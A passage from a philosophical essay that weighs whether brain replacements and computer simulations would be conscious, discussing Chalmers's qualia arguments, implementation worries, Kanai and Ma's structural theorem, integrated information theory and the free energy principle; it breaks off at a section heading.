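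This is a good reply if a new belief requires some change in what the brain is doing, as most people would accept. The assumption that rational people judge their experience correctly is easier to question. In every case we know of, living neurons produce both the experience and the judgment, so we have never been able to test whether the judgment would still match the experience if the material changed. We can't learn this from Joe's reports, because he would make the same ones whether or not his experience had faded.

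### Switching between two circuits

Even if the fading argument works, a silicon copy might see blue where you see red. The copy could still be right about how vivid and varied its experiences are, so Chalmers uses a second argument to rule out this difference in color experience.

Suppose your silicon copy sees blue where you see red, and a series of ten steps leads from you to the copy, each replacing another tenth of the brain with silicon. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so two neighbouring systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences. Suppose you are one of them and Bill is the other, with a silicon circuit where you have neurons. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that controls whether the neurons or the chips are connected to the rest of your brain.

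When they flip the switch, you become just like Bill except for some idle tissue. The apple on your desk should therefore look blue instead of red. If they flip the switch back and forth, its colour should keep changing before your eyes. But you wouldn't notice or even pause, however closely you were watching the apple, because the rest of your brain gets the same signals either way.

Chalmers thinks this is much harder to accept than Joe's case. He adds that the molecules in your neurons are always changing while the neurons keep doing the same job, so if the material itself affected experience, your experiences might be constantly shifting. This point is weaker, because someone who thinks that living tissue matters can say that one set of molecules in a living neuron is as good as another.

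Chalmers admits a few gaps. The two circuits have to run at the same speed, so the argument doesn't directly rule out different experiences in a much faster or slower system. The argument also allows for shifts in colour too small to notice. And he claims only that the laws of nature tie experience to organisation, not that the alternatives are inconceivable.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects that introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals from the back. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, reports a related objection from Block, who thinks that even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it would beg the question to infer that experience hadn't changed.

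These objections show that the argument isn't a proof, and Chalmers never said it was. The set-up guarantees that you won't notice a change even if there is one. But the argument makes the substrate view harder to defend. Anyone who thinks silicon would alter your experience has to accept that what you see could change completely while you were attending to it, with no effect on anything you thought, said or remembered.

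The switching argument may also support too much. You would fail to notice the switch whatever went on inside the backup circuit, as long as it sent out the right signals. It could be an enormous lookup table, like the spreadsheets that Pelczar puts in place of a brain. Pelczar welcomes this conclusion and uses a version of the argument to defend his own view. Most functionalists don't want to go that far. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, calls it troubling that an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as we are. Functionalists who deny that lookup tables can be conscious need to explain why your failure to notice counts as evidence when the new part is a set of chips but not when it is a table.

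### Whether any part could do exactly the same job

Godfrey-Smith has a more basic objection to step 2, which he credits to Rosa Cao. He doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain makes sense, because what a chip does can only be more or less similar to what a neuron does, and how similar depends on how finely you compare them. Suppose that the chip responds a millisecond late, or that two processes in different parts of the brain fall slightly out of step. Most people would say that the chip is still doing the same job, but on a finer comparison it isn't. Godfrey-Smith thinks that even the experience is very slightly different if the process underlying it lasts a millisecond longer.

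As the surgeons replace more neurons, these small differences would accumulate inside the brain and in behaviour. The puzzle about Joe requires everything except his experience to stay the same. If other things change too, Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to expect his experience to be unaffected. He also quotes Block on mechanisms that would be hard to copy at full speed in a small space, such as transmitters that seep slowly into the fluid between cells and molecules that pass directly from one neuron to the next.

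Chalmers replies that a living neuron's response varies randomly within some range, so a chip only has to give a response that the neuron could have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that this covers only a single operation. A neuron's own activity changes it, and it doesn't respond to the same stimulus the same way twice, so a small difference now affects how it will respond later.

Godfrey-Smith is right that a replaced brain would soon do something the original would not have done. But, as with the vat brain, an exact match seems too much to ask. A better test is whether the chips keep changing over the years in the ways living neurons do. Some chips might pass this test, but not those with fixed rules.

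Chalmers can also reply that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there can be no silicon copy to count against his principle. *How to resist the fading qualia argument* notes that the principle could be true even if only systems with neurons, glia and the like were conscious, because nothing else could have the right organisation. This reply would save the principle, but the argument for simulated brains would still need a replacement part that does what a neuron does.

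Defenders of step 2 therefore have to choose a grain. The coarser the grain, the easier it is to believe that a chip could do the same job, but the less clear it is that experience would stay the same. The level of neurons may be a good compromise, but this is an unsupported assumption in the replacement story.

Godfrey-Smith argues that the usual arguments against the importance of biology fail, but he doesn't claim to have shown that biology matters. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), a reply to Chalmers, he puts the probability that a simulation could have roughly humanlike experience at 10 per cent.

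### Simulated storms and simulated furnaces

Someone who accepts the silicon brain can still reject step 4. Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, uses the example of a furnace. A computer can simulate everything about how a furnace works, but the simulation can't heat a real house, because heating is a physical process and not a computation. Harnad thinks the brain seems different only because nobody except the thinker can observe thinking, whereas anyone can check that the house is still cold.

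Chalmers accepts that a simulation of some things lacks what the real thing has. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), he agrees that a stomach carries out some computation, as every physical system does, and that a computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything. Running that computation is therefore not what makes something digestion. He thinks that minds are different, and that any system running the right computation would have one. A simulated pocket calculator is an uncontroversial example of a simulation that does what the original does, because it really adds.

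Neither the storm nor the calculator settles whether consciousness is more like heating or more like adding. The replacement arguments are meant to give us a reason to think it is more like adding. If you replaced the burner in a furnace with a chip that sent the right signals to the thermostat, the house would get cold and someone would notice. If you replaced a person's neurons with chips, the person would go on talking and thinking as before. But we would find the same thing if Harnad were right, since on his view outsiders could not detect a loss of consciousness the way they can detect a loss of heat.

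In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers replies that we shouldn't expect the man to understand. He argues that the marks on paper have their own pattern of causes and effects, which the man helps along, and that any mind that resulted would belong to that pattern rather than to the man.

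### Rocks that run any program

This reply assumes there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of functionalism, argued that any ordinary object carries out every computation of a simple kind. If he was right, a mind could hardly depend on running the right program.

Radiation from outside keeps altering a rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can label its condition in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 as s₁ to s₇. A simple machine might switch back and forth between two states, A and B. If we count s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A and the others as B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would. We can match the rock in the same way to any machine that takes no inputs.

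Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. A real implementation would also have gone through the right states if circumstances had been different. A video of your life goes through the right sequence, but it would play the same way if someone watching asked a different question.

He then finds that the stricter condition isn't enough, because any object with a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays where you set it) can meet it for every machine without inputs. If the object also records all its inputs, it implements every machine with the same outward behaviour, however different that machine is inside.

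Chalmers adds a requirement about internal structure. The system must have many parts, each in its own physical region, and each part must change in the right way given the states of the others. He calls the corresponding abstract machine a combinatorial-state automaton. With 1,000 parts that can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and the system must respond correctly to every one. A rock has no realistic chance of doing so. A contrived system could still meet the requirement in theory, but Chalmers calculates that one with only three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

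Curtis Brown suggests that finite automata of this kind still have trivial implementations if they take no inputs. An isolated brain receives no inputs, but if its tissue is intact, it would still respond if someone stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. Chalmers makes the same point about the brains of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) rejects the appeal to what a system would have done, and argues that every open system at least goes through the states of a given program's run over a limited time. Tim Maudlin raises a similar worry with his imaginary machine Olympia.

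Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, raises a different problem, that one system might implement several minds at once. Chalmers accepts this for a computer running two suitable programs, which he expects would have two minds. This is odd, but much less damaging than the conclusion that a rock has every mind.

### Simulating, implementing and realising a structure

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give the strongest recent version of the argument because they try to say exactly what a simulation would have to share with a brain. They distinguish four relations a machine can have to a brain.

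- The machine simulates the brain if an observer interprets its states as standing for the brain's states, as meteorologists do with a model of a storm.
- It implements a computation if its physical states correspond to the computation's states and change in the matching way, for all the relevant inputs and disturbances and not just on one run.
- It intrinsically realises the computation if, in addition, the states in this correspondence are real divisions in the machine, which affect how it behaves and how it responds to interference. They can't just be groupings that an observer finds convenient.
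- It duplicates the brain if it also has the same physical make-up.

Kanai and Ma think that consciousness requires more than simulation but does not require duplication. In their view, if consciousness is computational at all, it depends on intrinsic realisation.

They illustrate the difference with a tiny system of two parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. You could build this with two registers that keep updating each other. You could also unfold it into a long chain, with a new pair of parts for every time step, or store the correct output for every series of inputs in a table. All three would give the same outputs, at least for the number of steps the chain covers.

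The registers, the chain and the simple table respond differently if you interfere with them. To hold y at 1 in the registers, you fix one part, and x is 1 from the next step on. In the chain, no single part plays the role of y over time, so you would have to fix a series of parts. The simple table has no part corresponding to y that you could fix. Kanai and Ma therefore count only the registers as realising the original structure. They don't claim that this toy system is conscious, or that consciousness needs lasting parts of this kind. The example shows only that systems with identical behaviour can differ in ways that might matter to a theory of consciousness.

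For a machine M to realise the relevant structure of a brain B, there must be a one-to-one pairing, h, between their intrinsic states at some level of detail, and similar pairings for inputs, interventions and measurements. If an input or intervention takes B from state s to state s′, the matching one must take M from h(s) to h(s′). M's internal parts would also have to respond as B's would in situations that never arise. If the body or surroundings are part of B's relevant structure, M must include counterparts of those too.

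Let K(P) be the intrinsic structure of a system P, and let Q(P) be some fact about its consciousness. Kanai and Ma assume that Q depends only on this structure, so that Q(P) = F(K(P)), where the rule F gives the same answer for any two structures that match. Their preservation theorem is then:

If M realises the structure of B, then Q(M) = Q(B).

If consciousness depends only on a certain kind of structure, and a machine M really has the same structure of that kind as a conscious brain B, then M is conscious in the same way as B. Formally, K(M) and K(B) match, so F has the same value for both.

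Kanai and Ma admit that the theorem "follows almost immediately from the definitions", and say that they intended this. The theorem doesn't show that consciousness depends on such structure, or that any computer has it. Its purpose is to make critics do more than say that a simulation isn't the real thing. They have to either reject the assumption about structure or say which structure the simulation lacks.

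It is useful to ask critics to name the missing structure. If a critic thinks that metabolism matters, for example, Kanai and Ma would include it in the structure that a machine must have, and agree that a simulation without it fails. But since they can add any answer to the required structure, the theorem alone gives us no reason to expect that a given simulation is conscious. Critics may also be unable to name the missing structure simply because nobody yet knows which structure consciousness depends on, in which case their failure to name it would be weak evidence that nothing is missing.

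Kanai and Ma also prove an approximate version of their result, which is relevant to Godfrey-Smith's point about millisecond differences in timing. If two structures differ by less than ε, and experience never changes more than L times as much as structure does, then the experiences differ by less than L × ε. If L were small, a slightly late chip would change experience very little. Nobody knows what L is or how to measure either difference, so the result makes the disagreement about grain more precise but doesn't resolve it. Kanai and Ma leave open which grain is right.

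### From many silicon neurons to one processor

The silicon brain in step 3 has a separate working part for every neuron, whereas an ordinary computer has only stored numbers and a shared processor. You can't turn the silicon brain into the computer by replacing each chip with a part that does the same job, because a stored number does nothing by itself.

The timing also differs, because the chips all work at once while a single processor updates the neurons one at a time. The processor must also keep the old values until it has finished using them to calculate the new ones. Partway through an update, some neurons have new values and others still have old ones, and this mixture may not match any state that the silicon brain passes through.

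Chalmers connects a brain to a simulation through a series of gradual changes. In the 1995 paper, he imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who follows instructions and passes on signals. One person then takes over a neighbour's job, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, and the mergers continue until a single person does everything from an enormous pile of notes. Chalmers thinks that if the marks on paper still depend on one another as the neurons did, the same arguments apply and the whole system has experiences.

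This defence does supply intermediate cases, and for each one we can ask whether someone like Joe could be so wrong about his experience. But these cases change more than the material. Each time two workers merge, fewer parts are active and more of the influence between neurons passes through the same worker. On Chalmers's definition, the organisation stays the same as long as the marks depend on one another in the same pattern. Someone who thinks it matters which parts act directly on which will say every merger changes the organisation. Chalmers can answer that the person would never notice the mergers, but the person wouldn't notice a change to a lookup table either.

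Chalmers's account of implementation has a further problem. To stop systems such as rocks from qualifying, he required every part of the computation to have its own physical region. Many ordinary computers don't meet this requirement, because virtual memory can move a stored value from place to place and use a pointer to keep track of it. Chalmers noticed this in 1996 and suggested either relaxing the requirement or saying that the computer directly implements a more complicated automaton, which is mathematically related to the brain's. He left open how far the conditions could be relaxed before the wrong systems qualified again.

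Kanai and Ma don't show that a simulation has everything a brain in a vat has, either. They say that a stored-program computer "may or may not" realise the right structure, depending on how its hardware and the virtual machine running on it are organised. Integrated information theory implies that it would not, although Kanai and Ma question the theory's use of hardware elements as the units of analysis.

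A computer with a separate physical unit for every neuron, connected as the neurons were, would avoid these problems, because it would be the silicon brain of step 3. For an ordinary computer, a defender of step 4 has to show that influence passing through memory and a shared processor is as good as one part acting directly on another.

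## Why a perfect simulation might not be conscious according to integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a reason to think that a simulated brain would not be conscious. According to IIT, a system is conscious because of how its physical parts act on one another. The neurons in a vat brain act on one another much as they did in the skull, but the stored numbers in a simulation interact only through a shared processor. IIT therefore implies that even a perfect simulation would not have the brain's experience.

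According to IIT, then, the physical make-up of a mind matters, but it doesn't have to be living tissue. A proponent interviewed in Communications of the ACM expects that a supercomputer simulating a brain in full biological detail would not be conscious, but that a neuromorphic computer, with circuits laid out like networks of neurons, might be. So an IIT theorist can accept that a silicon brain could be conscious while denying that a program replacing it would be.

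### From experience to causal power

IIT starts from experience rather than from the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five features they think every experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it is unitary, it is definite and it has structure. They turn each feature into a requirement on physical systems, using the principle that to exist physically is to have causes and effects. Because an experience exists for the one who has it, a conscious system must have causal power over itself. Because an experience is unitary, this power must belong to the system as a whole and not just to its parts taken separately.

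IIT's step from features of experience to physical requirements is open to doubt. Seeing an apple while hearing a bell may be a single experience, but it doesn't follow that its physical basis must be unified in a matching way. IIT's proponents treat these requirements as postulates, which they have to justify by showing how much the theory explains.

IIT uses two main numbers, which Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory*. It uses the first, system integrated information (φₛ), to identify which parts of the world are conscious systems. φₛ measures how much information the present state of a set of units carries about the whole set's previous and next states, beyond what its parts carry separately. The second, structure integrated information (Φ), is the sum of the integrated information of the many overlapping groups of units inside a system identified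 using φₛ. IIT treats this sum as the system's quantity of consciousness.

To calculate these numbers, you treat all of a system's possible states as equally likely and work out what would follow from each. Recording what the system does isn't enough. A silent neuron can therefore contribute to an experience, because what happens next depends on whether it is silent or active.

### A worked example with two units

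Take two units, A and B, that are each either on or off. At every step, each copies the state that the other had a moment ago. If A is on and B is off now, A will be off and B will be on at the next step. There are four possible next states, so someone who knows the present state has gained two bits of information about the next one. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

To find out how unified the pair is, you replace one unit's influence on the other with a coin toss. If A no longer influences B, you can still predict A's next state, but B's is random, so you lose one of the two bits. The same happens if B no longer influences A.

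In a one-way pair, by contrast, B copies A, but A ignores B and changes at random. From the pair's present state you can predict only B's next state, which is one bit of information. The table shows how much information remains after each cut.

| What you cut | Units that copy each other | One-way pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| A's influence on B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B's influence on A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
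| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

IIT uses the cut that loses the least information, since a system is only as unified as its weakest connection. For the units that copy each other, even that cut loses one bit, so their integrated information is 1 on this simplified measure. In the one-way pair, cutting the connection from B to A loses nothing, because B has no influence on A. The pair's integrated information is therefore 0, so under IIT it is not a conscious system and has no Φ of its own. The full calculation also includes past causes, considers divisions into any number of parts, and uses a more elaborate measure than bits.

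Any network in which signals only move forward can be divided in the same way without loss, however large it is and however cleverly it behaves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* therefore says that, according to IIT, only systems with feedback loops are conscious.

### Why only the maximum counts

Suppose we add a third unit, C, which copies A but affects neither A nor B. If we treat all three as one system, cutting C's influence on the others changes nothing, so the system scores 0. The pair A and B still scores 1. The conscious system, if there is one, therefore includes A and B but not C.

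IIT's exclusion rule generalises this. A set of units is a conscious system only if its φₛ is higher than that of every other set that overlaps with it. If two tightly connected groups of units are joined by a weak link, the whole might have some integrated information, but less than either group, because cutting the link loses little. In that case, each group would be a conscious system, but the whole would not.

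The rule also determines the grain at which the system is described, including the length of a time step and what counts as a unit's state, such as whether a neuron fires or how many times a group of neurons fires in an interval. According to IIT, the correct grain is the one that gives the highest integrated information, and the system has no experiences at any other grain.

### A computer that simulates four units

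In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall, Tononi and colleagues applied IIT to a computer and the system it simulates. They worked with pairs of small systems made of Boolean units, which are either on or off and follow simple logical rules. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other with full functional equivalence.

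*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares a target system, PQRS, with a 117-unit computer that produced the same outputs. PQRS had a Φ of 391.25 ibits, IIT's unit of integrated information, while the computer's Φ was under 6 ibits.

The computer is far bigger than its target, so size can't explain its low score. According to Philosophy Now's *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, ordinary computers score low because each transistor connects to only a few others. Cutting a computer in two therefore loses much less information than cutting a brain in two. Small clusters of parts can have more integrated information than the whole machine, and the exclusion rule then assigns consciousness to the clusters instead of the whole. On this analysis, a computer running a simulated brain would contain many separate systems with almost no experience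 each, and no large system with an experience like yours.

Findlay and colleagues also conclude that the result doesn't depend on what the target system does. This makes sense if the low score comes from the hardware, because loading a new program changes what's in memory but not the wiring. The proponent in Communications of the ACM likewise expects integrated information to be minute whether the machine is playing poker or simulating the weather or a brain.

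The separation of function from Φ also occurs in systems other than computers. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss an example from IIT 4.0 of three systems that perform the same function and go through the same overall changes of state, but have different values of Φ.

This work shows what IIT implies, and Findlay and colleagues present it that way. It is not independent evidence that simulations lack experience, because someone who rejects IIT has no reason to think that 391 ibits bring more experience than 6. Applying the result to a brain also requires some extrapolation from a four-unit target. The argument about wiring makes this reasonable, but nobody has done the calculation for a machine large enough to simulate a person.

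Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, defend the same conclusion with an analogy. Mass bends space-time, but a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They think consciousness likewise comes from a physical system's real causal power, and that a simulation has only virtual causal power. The analogy has the same weakness as Searle's storm, since a functionalist will say that consciousness is more like adding than like mass. But Tononi and Koch accept that the computer itself is as real as the brain, and IIT, unlike the storm analogy, provides a way to ask what causal power the computer has over itself.

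### What the theory implies for a brain in a vat

IIT implies almost the opposite about a vat brain. Integrated information depends on a system's present state and the mechanisms inside it. The eye sends a lot of information to the brain but gets hardly any back, so it resembles A in the one-way pair. If the eye and the visual cortex are treated as one system, cutting the cortex's influence on the eye would change that system very little. So the eye was probably never part of the conscious system, and cutting the optic nerve leaves the connections within the cortex in place.

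Loops also pass through the body, as when the brain moves a hand and the eyes and skin send back signals about the movement. The brain and body together would therefore have some integrated information. But these loops are slow and narrow compared with the connections within the cortex, so the cortex alone would probably have more. If so, IIT counts neither the body nor the world as part of the conscious system, and losing them need not lower Φ.

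According to *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, Tononi and colleagues give the example of a dreaming brain, which still produces experiences while cut off from the world in a paralysed body. They agree that the environment shaped the brain through evolution and shapes each person's brain as it develops, but they think that once a brain with the right causal structure exists, it is enough for consciousness. So they take the brain-only side against the enactivists, although the dreamer in their example still has a living body.

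Isolation could lower Φ indirectly. During deep sleep, neurons have the same connections as when a person is awake, but they respond to one another differently. Researchers can detect this by applying a magnetic pulse to the head and recording the brain's electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads across the cortex and differs from place to place. Barrett and colleagues report that in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and is much the same at every electrode. The perturbational complexity index, which measures the variety of the response, is reliably lower in those states.

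A vat brain with no sensory signals might drift into something like deep sleep, and a piece of cortex kept alive by itself would lose the brainstem signals that help keep it awake. So under IIT, an isolated brain with intact wiring is conscious only if its neurons can still affect one another in varied ways.

Under IIT's exclusion rule, attaching an ordinary computer to a vat brain's nerves wouldn't make much difference, since the brain would be more integrated than the brain and computer together. But if engineers attached a device with such dense two-way connections that the combination was more integrated than the brain, the brain would no longer be a conscious system in its own right, even if all its neurons carried on exactly as before. Barrett and colleagues report an objection by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch that this conflicts with IIT's claim that consciousness is intrinsic.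 They reply that "intrinsic" only has to mean that consciousness doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view. That removes the contradiction, but it is still surprising that something outside the brain could have this effect.

### Evidence from living brains

The experiments with magnetic pulses are the best-known evidence for IIT, and doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues think the results are encouraging but don't test the theory's distinctive claims. The results also fit weaker theories, on which integration accompanies consciousness in human brains but isn't identical to it. They arguably fit global neuronal workspace theory too, on which we become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems.

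The index is also only a proxy for Φ. Calling it an approximation would require a limit on how far it can be from the true value, and Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can give one because Φ isn't well defined for a brain. The formula for Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present state. At the usual levels of description, a brain's next state also depends on its earlier states, and the theory doesn't settle how to handle that.

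Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, so IIT's proponents rely on toy models and general facts about wiring when they claim that a brain has a high Φ and a computer a low one. That evidence may be enough for a rough comparison, but it is odd to be confident that a computer has a lower Φ than a brain when nobody can yet calculate Φ for a brain.

Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory also took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which rival theorists agree in advance on experiments that should distinguish between their theories. The full results came out in 2025. Christof Koch, who has worked on IIT with Tononi, describes the contest as unresolved in Scientific American. The evidence partly conflicted about which brain areas are responsible for seeing a face or an object, although Koch thinks it showed that the prefrontal cortex is less important than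 many had believed. Koch conceded a bet he had made with Chalmers.

These experiments measured where and when brain activity occurs as people look at things. They didn't compare a brain with a computer that behaves the same way, so even results that clearly favored IIT would have supported its claim about simulations only indirectly. The mixed results give little support to either side on that question.

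### Same behaviour from different wiring

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published the unfolding argument, which is meant to show that experiments couldn't support IIT's claim even in principle.

1. For a limited run, you can turn any network with feedback into a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. (Kanai and Ma's long chain of parts is an example.)
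2. IIT implies that the network with feedback can be conscious and that the one-way network can't be.
3. Experimenters find out what someone is experiencing from what that person says and does.
4. The two networks would say and do the same things, so no experiment of this kind could show that only one of them is conscious.

According to *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), the argument applies to every theory in which consciousness depends on causal structure regardless of that structure's outward effects. The argument also implies that matching brain activity to people's reports can't confirm such a theory.

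Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that the science of consciousness should go beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig have since defended the unfolding argument in *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument*.

The argument does show that behaviour can't settle whether two systems that behave identically differ in consciousness. But functionalists face this problem too, because the one-way network's behaviour gives them no more evidence that it is conscious than it gives IIT theorists that it isn't. Both have to develop a theory using human beings, whose reports are reasonably trustworthy, and then extend it to systems whose reports can't settle the question. Scientists often extend theories to cases they can't observe, and this is reasonable when the theory has done well in the cases they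 can. IIT probably hasn't had enough success so far to justify much confidence in what it implies about computers.

Kanai and Ma reply that the two networks still differ in how they respond to interference, as their registers and chain do. In their view, the argument counts against theories based only on inputs and outputs, or only on what a system actually does, but not against theories based also on how its parts would respond to interference. The different responses show that the difference in structure is real and that experimenters can detect it, but not that it affects experience, which Doerig and colleagues say nobody could test.

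### Grids that would be conscious

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014), in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, objected that IIT attributes consciousness to things that plainly lack it. A standard example is a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. You can't divide any unbroken patch without cutting a connection, so every patch contributes to Φ, and a large grid contains very many patches. As the grid grows, Φ increases without limit, even if all the gates are inactive. If a higher Φ means more consciousness, a big enough grid would be more conscious than any human.

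Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. He called his reply *Why Scott Should Stare at a Blank Wall and Reconsider (or, the Conscious Grid)*. A blank wall still looks spread out in space, and IIT's proponents think a grid has the right structure for an experience of empty space.

Barrett and colleagues try to make this easier to accept. They agree that an inactive grid would have a high Φ, but say it would experience only an empty, unchanging expanse, without even a sense of time passing. They suggest also considering how varied an experience is and how it changes, and by those standards the grid would be only minimally conscious. This makes the result less absurd, but it means giving up the idea that Φ alone measures how conscious something is. Barrett and colleagues also admit that it may still be a problem if the grid has any experience.

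IIT implies that an idle grid is conscious and that a computer that can do everything a person does is not. Someone who finds the first claim incredible has reason to distrust the theory, and so its conclusion that simulated brains are not conscious. An IIT theorist can answer that intuitions about which things are conscious depend mostly on behaviour, which IIT gives us reason not to rely on. That answer is consistent, but it would be more convincing if there were strong independent evidence for IIT.

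### Replacing a brain with a growing computer

Gradual replacement is a problem for IIT only if the new parts share a processor. If a single ordinary computer gradually took over the work of your neurons, with connectors passing the right signals to those that remained, you would go on talking and reasoning as before. IIT implies that the computer and your remaining neurons wouldn't form one large integrated system, so your experience would shrink or break up while you went on describing it as rich and vivid. You would be in the same position as Joe in Chalmers's argument.

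If IIT is true, it is an exception to Chalmers's point that fundamental laws don't contain sudden jumps. If one set of neurons has slightly more integrated information than another that overlaps with it, a tiny change in those amounts can reverse which has more, and the boundary of the conscious system would then move all at once. So IIT's proponents can explain why there might be a jump, but they still have to accept that you wouldn't notice it.

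IIT also has difficulty explaining how we know that its starting points are true. A perfect simulation of an IIT theorist would declare, just as confidently as the theorist, that its experience was unitary, specific and definite. According to IIT, the simulation has no such experience. An IIT theorist can reply that people know about their experience by having it, and don't infer it from their own words. That seems right, but the theorist's brain would produce the same words and the same confidence for much the same functional reasons as the program does, so it is hard to see how the experience helps to explain why the theorist believes in the five features.

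### Whether the hardware is the right grain

Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT mainly about how to choose a system's units. When IIT's proponents analyse a computer, they usually start with the hardware elements. Kanai and Ma think this choice comes from outside the system, since "digital computer" is our category. The system's natural units might instead be combinations of hardware elements, and they think IIT could in principle apply to those too.

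The computer simulating PQRS must hold values for P, Q, R and S in its memory. If we look only at these values, and only once per complete update, they change just as the four original units do. If someone alters the value for P, the others respond as the original units would. At this grain, the computer seems to have the causal structure that it lacked at the level of its hardware.

An IIT theorist could reply that the four values aren't four separate physical parts, because P's influence on Q passes through the same processor as R's influence on S. IIT divides matter into discrete components, and there may be no way to divide the machine into four components that each do the whole job of one original unit. This is a good reason for an IIT theorist to reject the coarser description. A functionalist will ask why experience should depend on whether the values share machinery if each still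 responds correctly to the others.

Even if the simulation did have integrated information at the coarser grain, IIT's exclusion rule would disregard it if some finer grain scored higher. Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that a system has experiences at more than one grain at once, in which case the low-level activity of the hardware would not prevent the simulated brain from being conscious. They claim that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on the exclusion rule, not that the rule is false. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but arguably the only one of IIT's starting points that isn't obvious from introspection. They also note that nobody has investigated how to search all the possible grains of a real system for the one with the most integrated information.

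Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, use the chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that carries out photosynthesis, to compare two possibilities. If consciousness depends on molecules, a digital brain lacks it for the same reason that a simulated chloroplast cannot photosynthesize. If consciousness instead depends on a coarser pattern of causes and effects, a computer might have that pattern at the right level of detail.

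IIT at least has a rule for finding the right grain, or level of description, whereas Kanai and Ma admit that they don't yet have one. A functionalist who rejects IIT's exclusion postulate needs another way to choose, or must accept that one computer might have several minds at once, each at a different level.

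## Whether the conscious part could be moved into a body

Someone can reject integrated information theory and still think that a program on an ordinary computer lacks something that a brain in a vat has. Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, points to a practical difference. Surgeons with good enough tools could put a vat brain into a body without changing its internal connections. But if a single computer simulates both a brain and the world around it, no separate piece of the machine is the simulated brain, so nothing could be moved into a body.

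Wiese assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in a living organism, but not that they are enough in every system. An artificial system might also need something else, which he calls X. To find a candidate for X, he uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework from the neuroscientist Karl Friston that describes how things that persist stay the kind of thing they are.

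### Two descriptions of the same brain

The free energy principle divides the world into internal states, external states and the boundary states between them. For a brain, these are roughly the activity inside it, everything outside, and the senses and muscles that connect the two. The inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary. Once you know the state of the boundary, knowing more about the outside doesn't help you infer the state of the inside.

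To survive, an organism has to stay within a narrow range of states. A human body, for example, stays close to 37°C. In the free energy principle, a state's surprisal measures how unusual it is. Surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of organism in that state. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of about 0.7, and a probability of 1/1,000 gives about 6.9. An organism that kept entering states with high surprisal would soon die.

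Now suppose that some neurons fire faster when it is warmer outside. You could describe them physically, by saying how their firing rates change and how likely each rate is. You could also treat each firing rate as an estimate of the temperature outside, and each change in the rate as a revision of the estimate. On this second description, the brain is keeping down a quantity called variational free energy, F:

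F = surprisal + mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between the brain's estimate of the outside world and the actual probabilities, given the state of the boundary. It can't be negative, so F is never lower than surprisal.

Wiese calls the two descriptions the physical dynamics and the computational dynamics. The physical dynamics determine the computational dynamics, but not the reverse, because the computational description leaves out details such as random fluctuations of single neurons. A computer could therefore have the same computational dynamics as a brain while its parts interacted quite differently, and X might be something about how the parts interact.

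The free energy principle isn't a theory of consciousness. Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, point out that it also applies to single cells, so lowering free energy can't be enough for consciousness. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, have since proposed a theory of consciousness based on active inference, which applies the principle to perception and action. Some critics doubt that the principle fully captures how living things are organised, but Wiese sets that worry aside.

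### Wiese's four conditions

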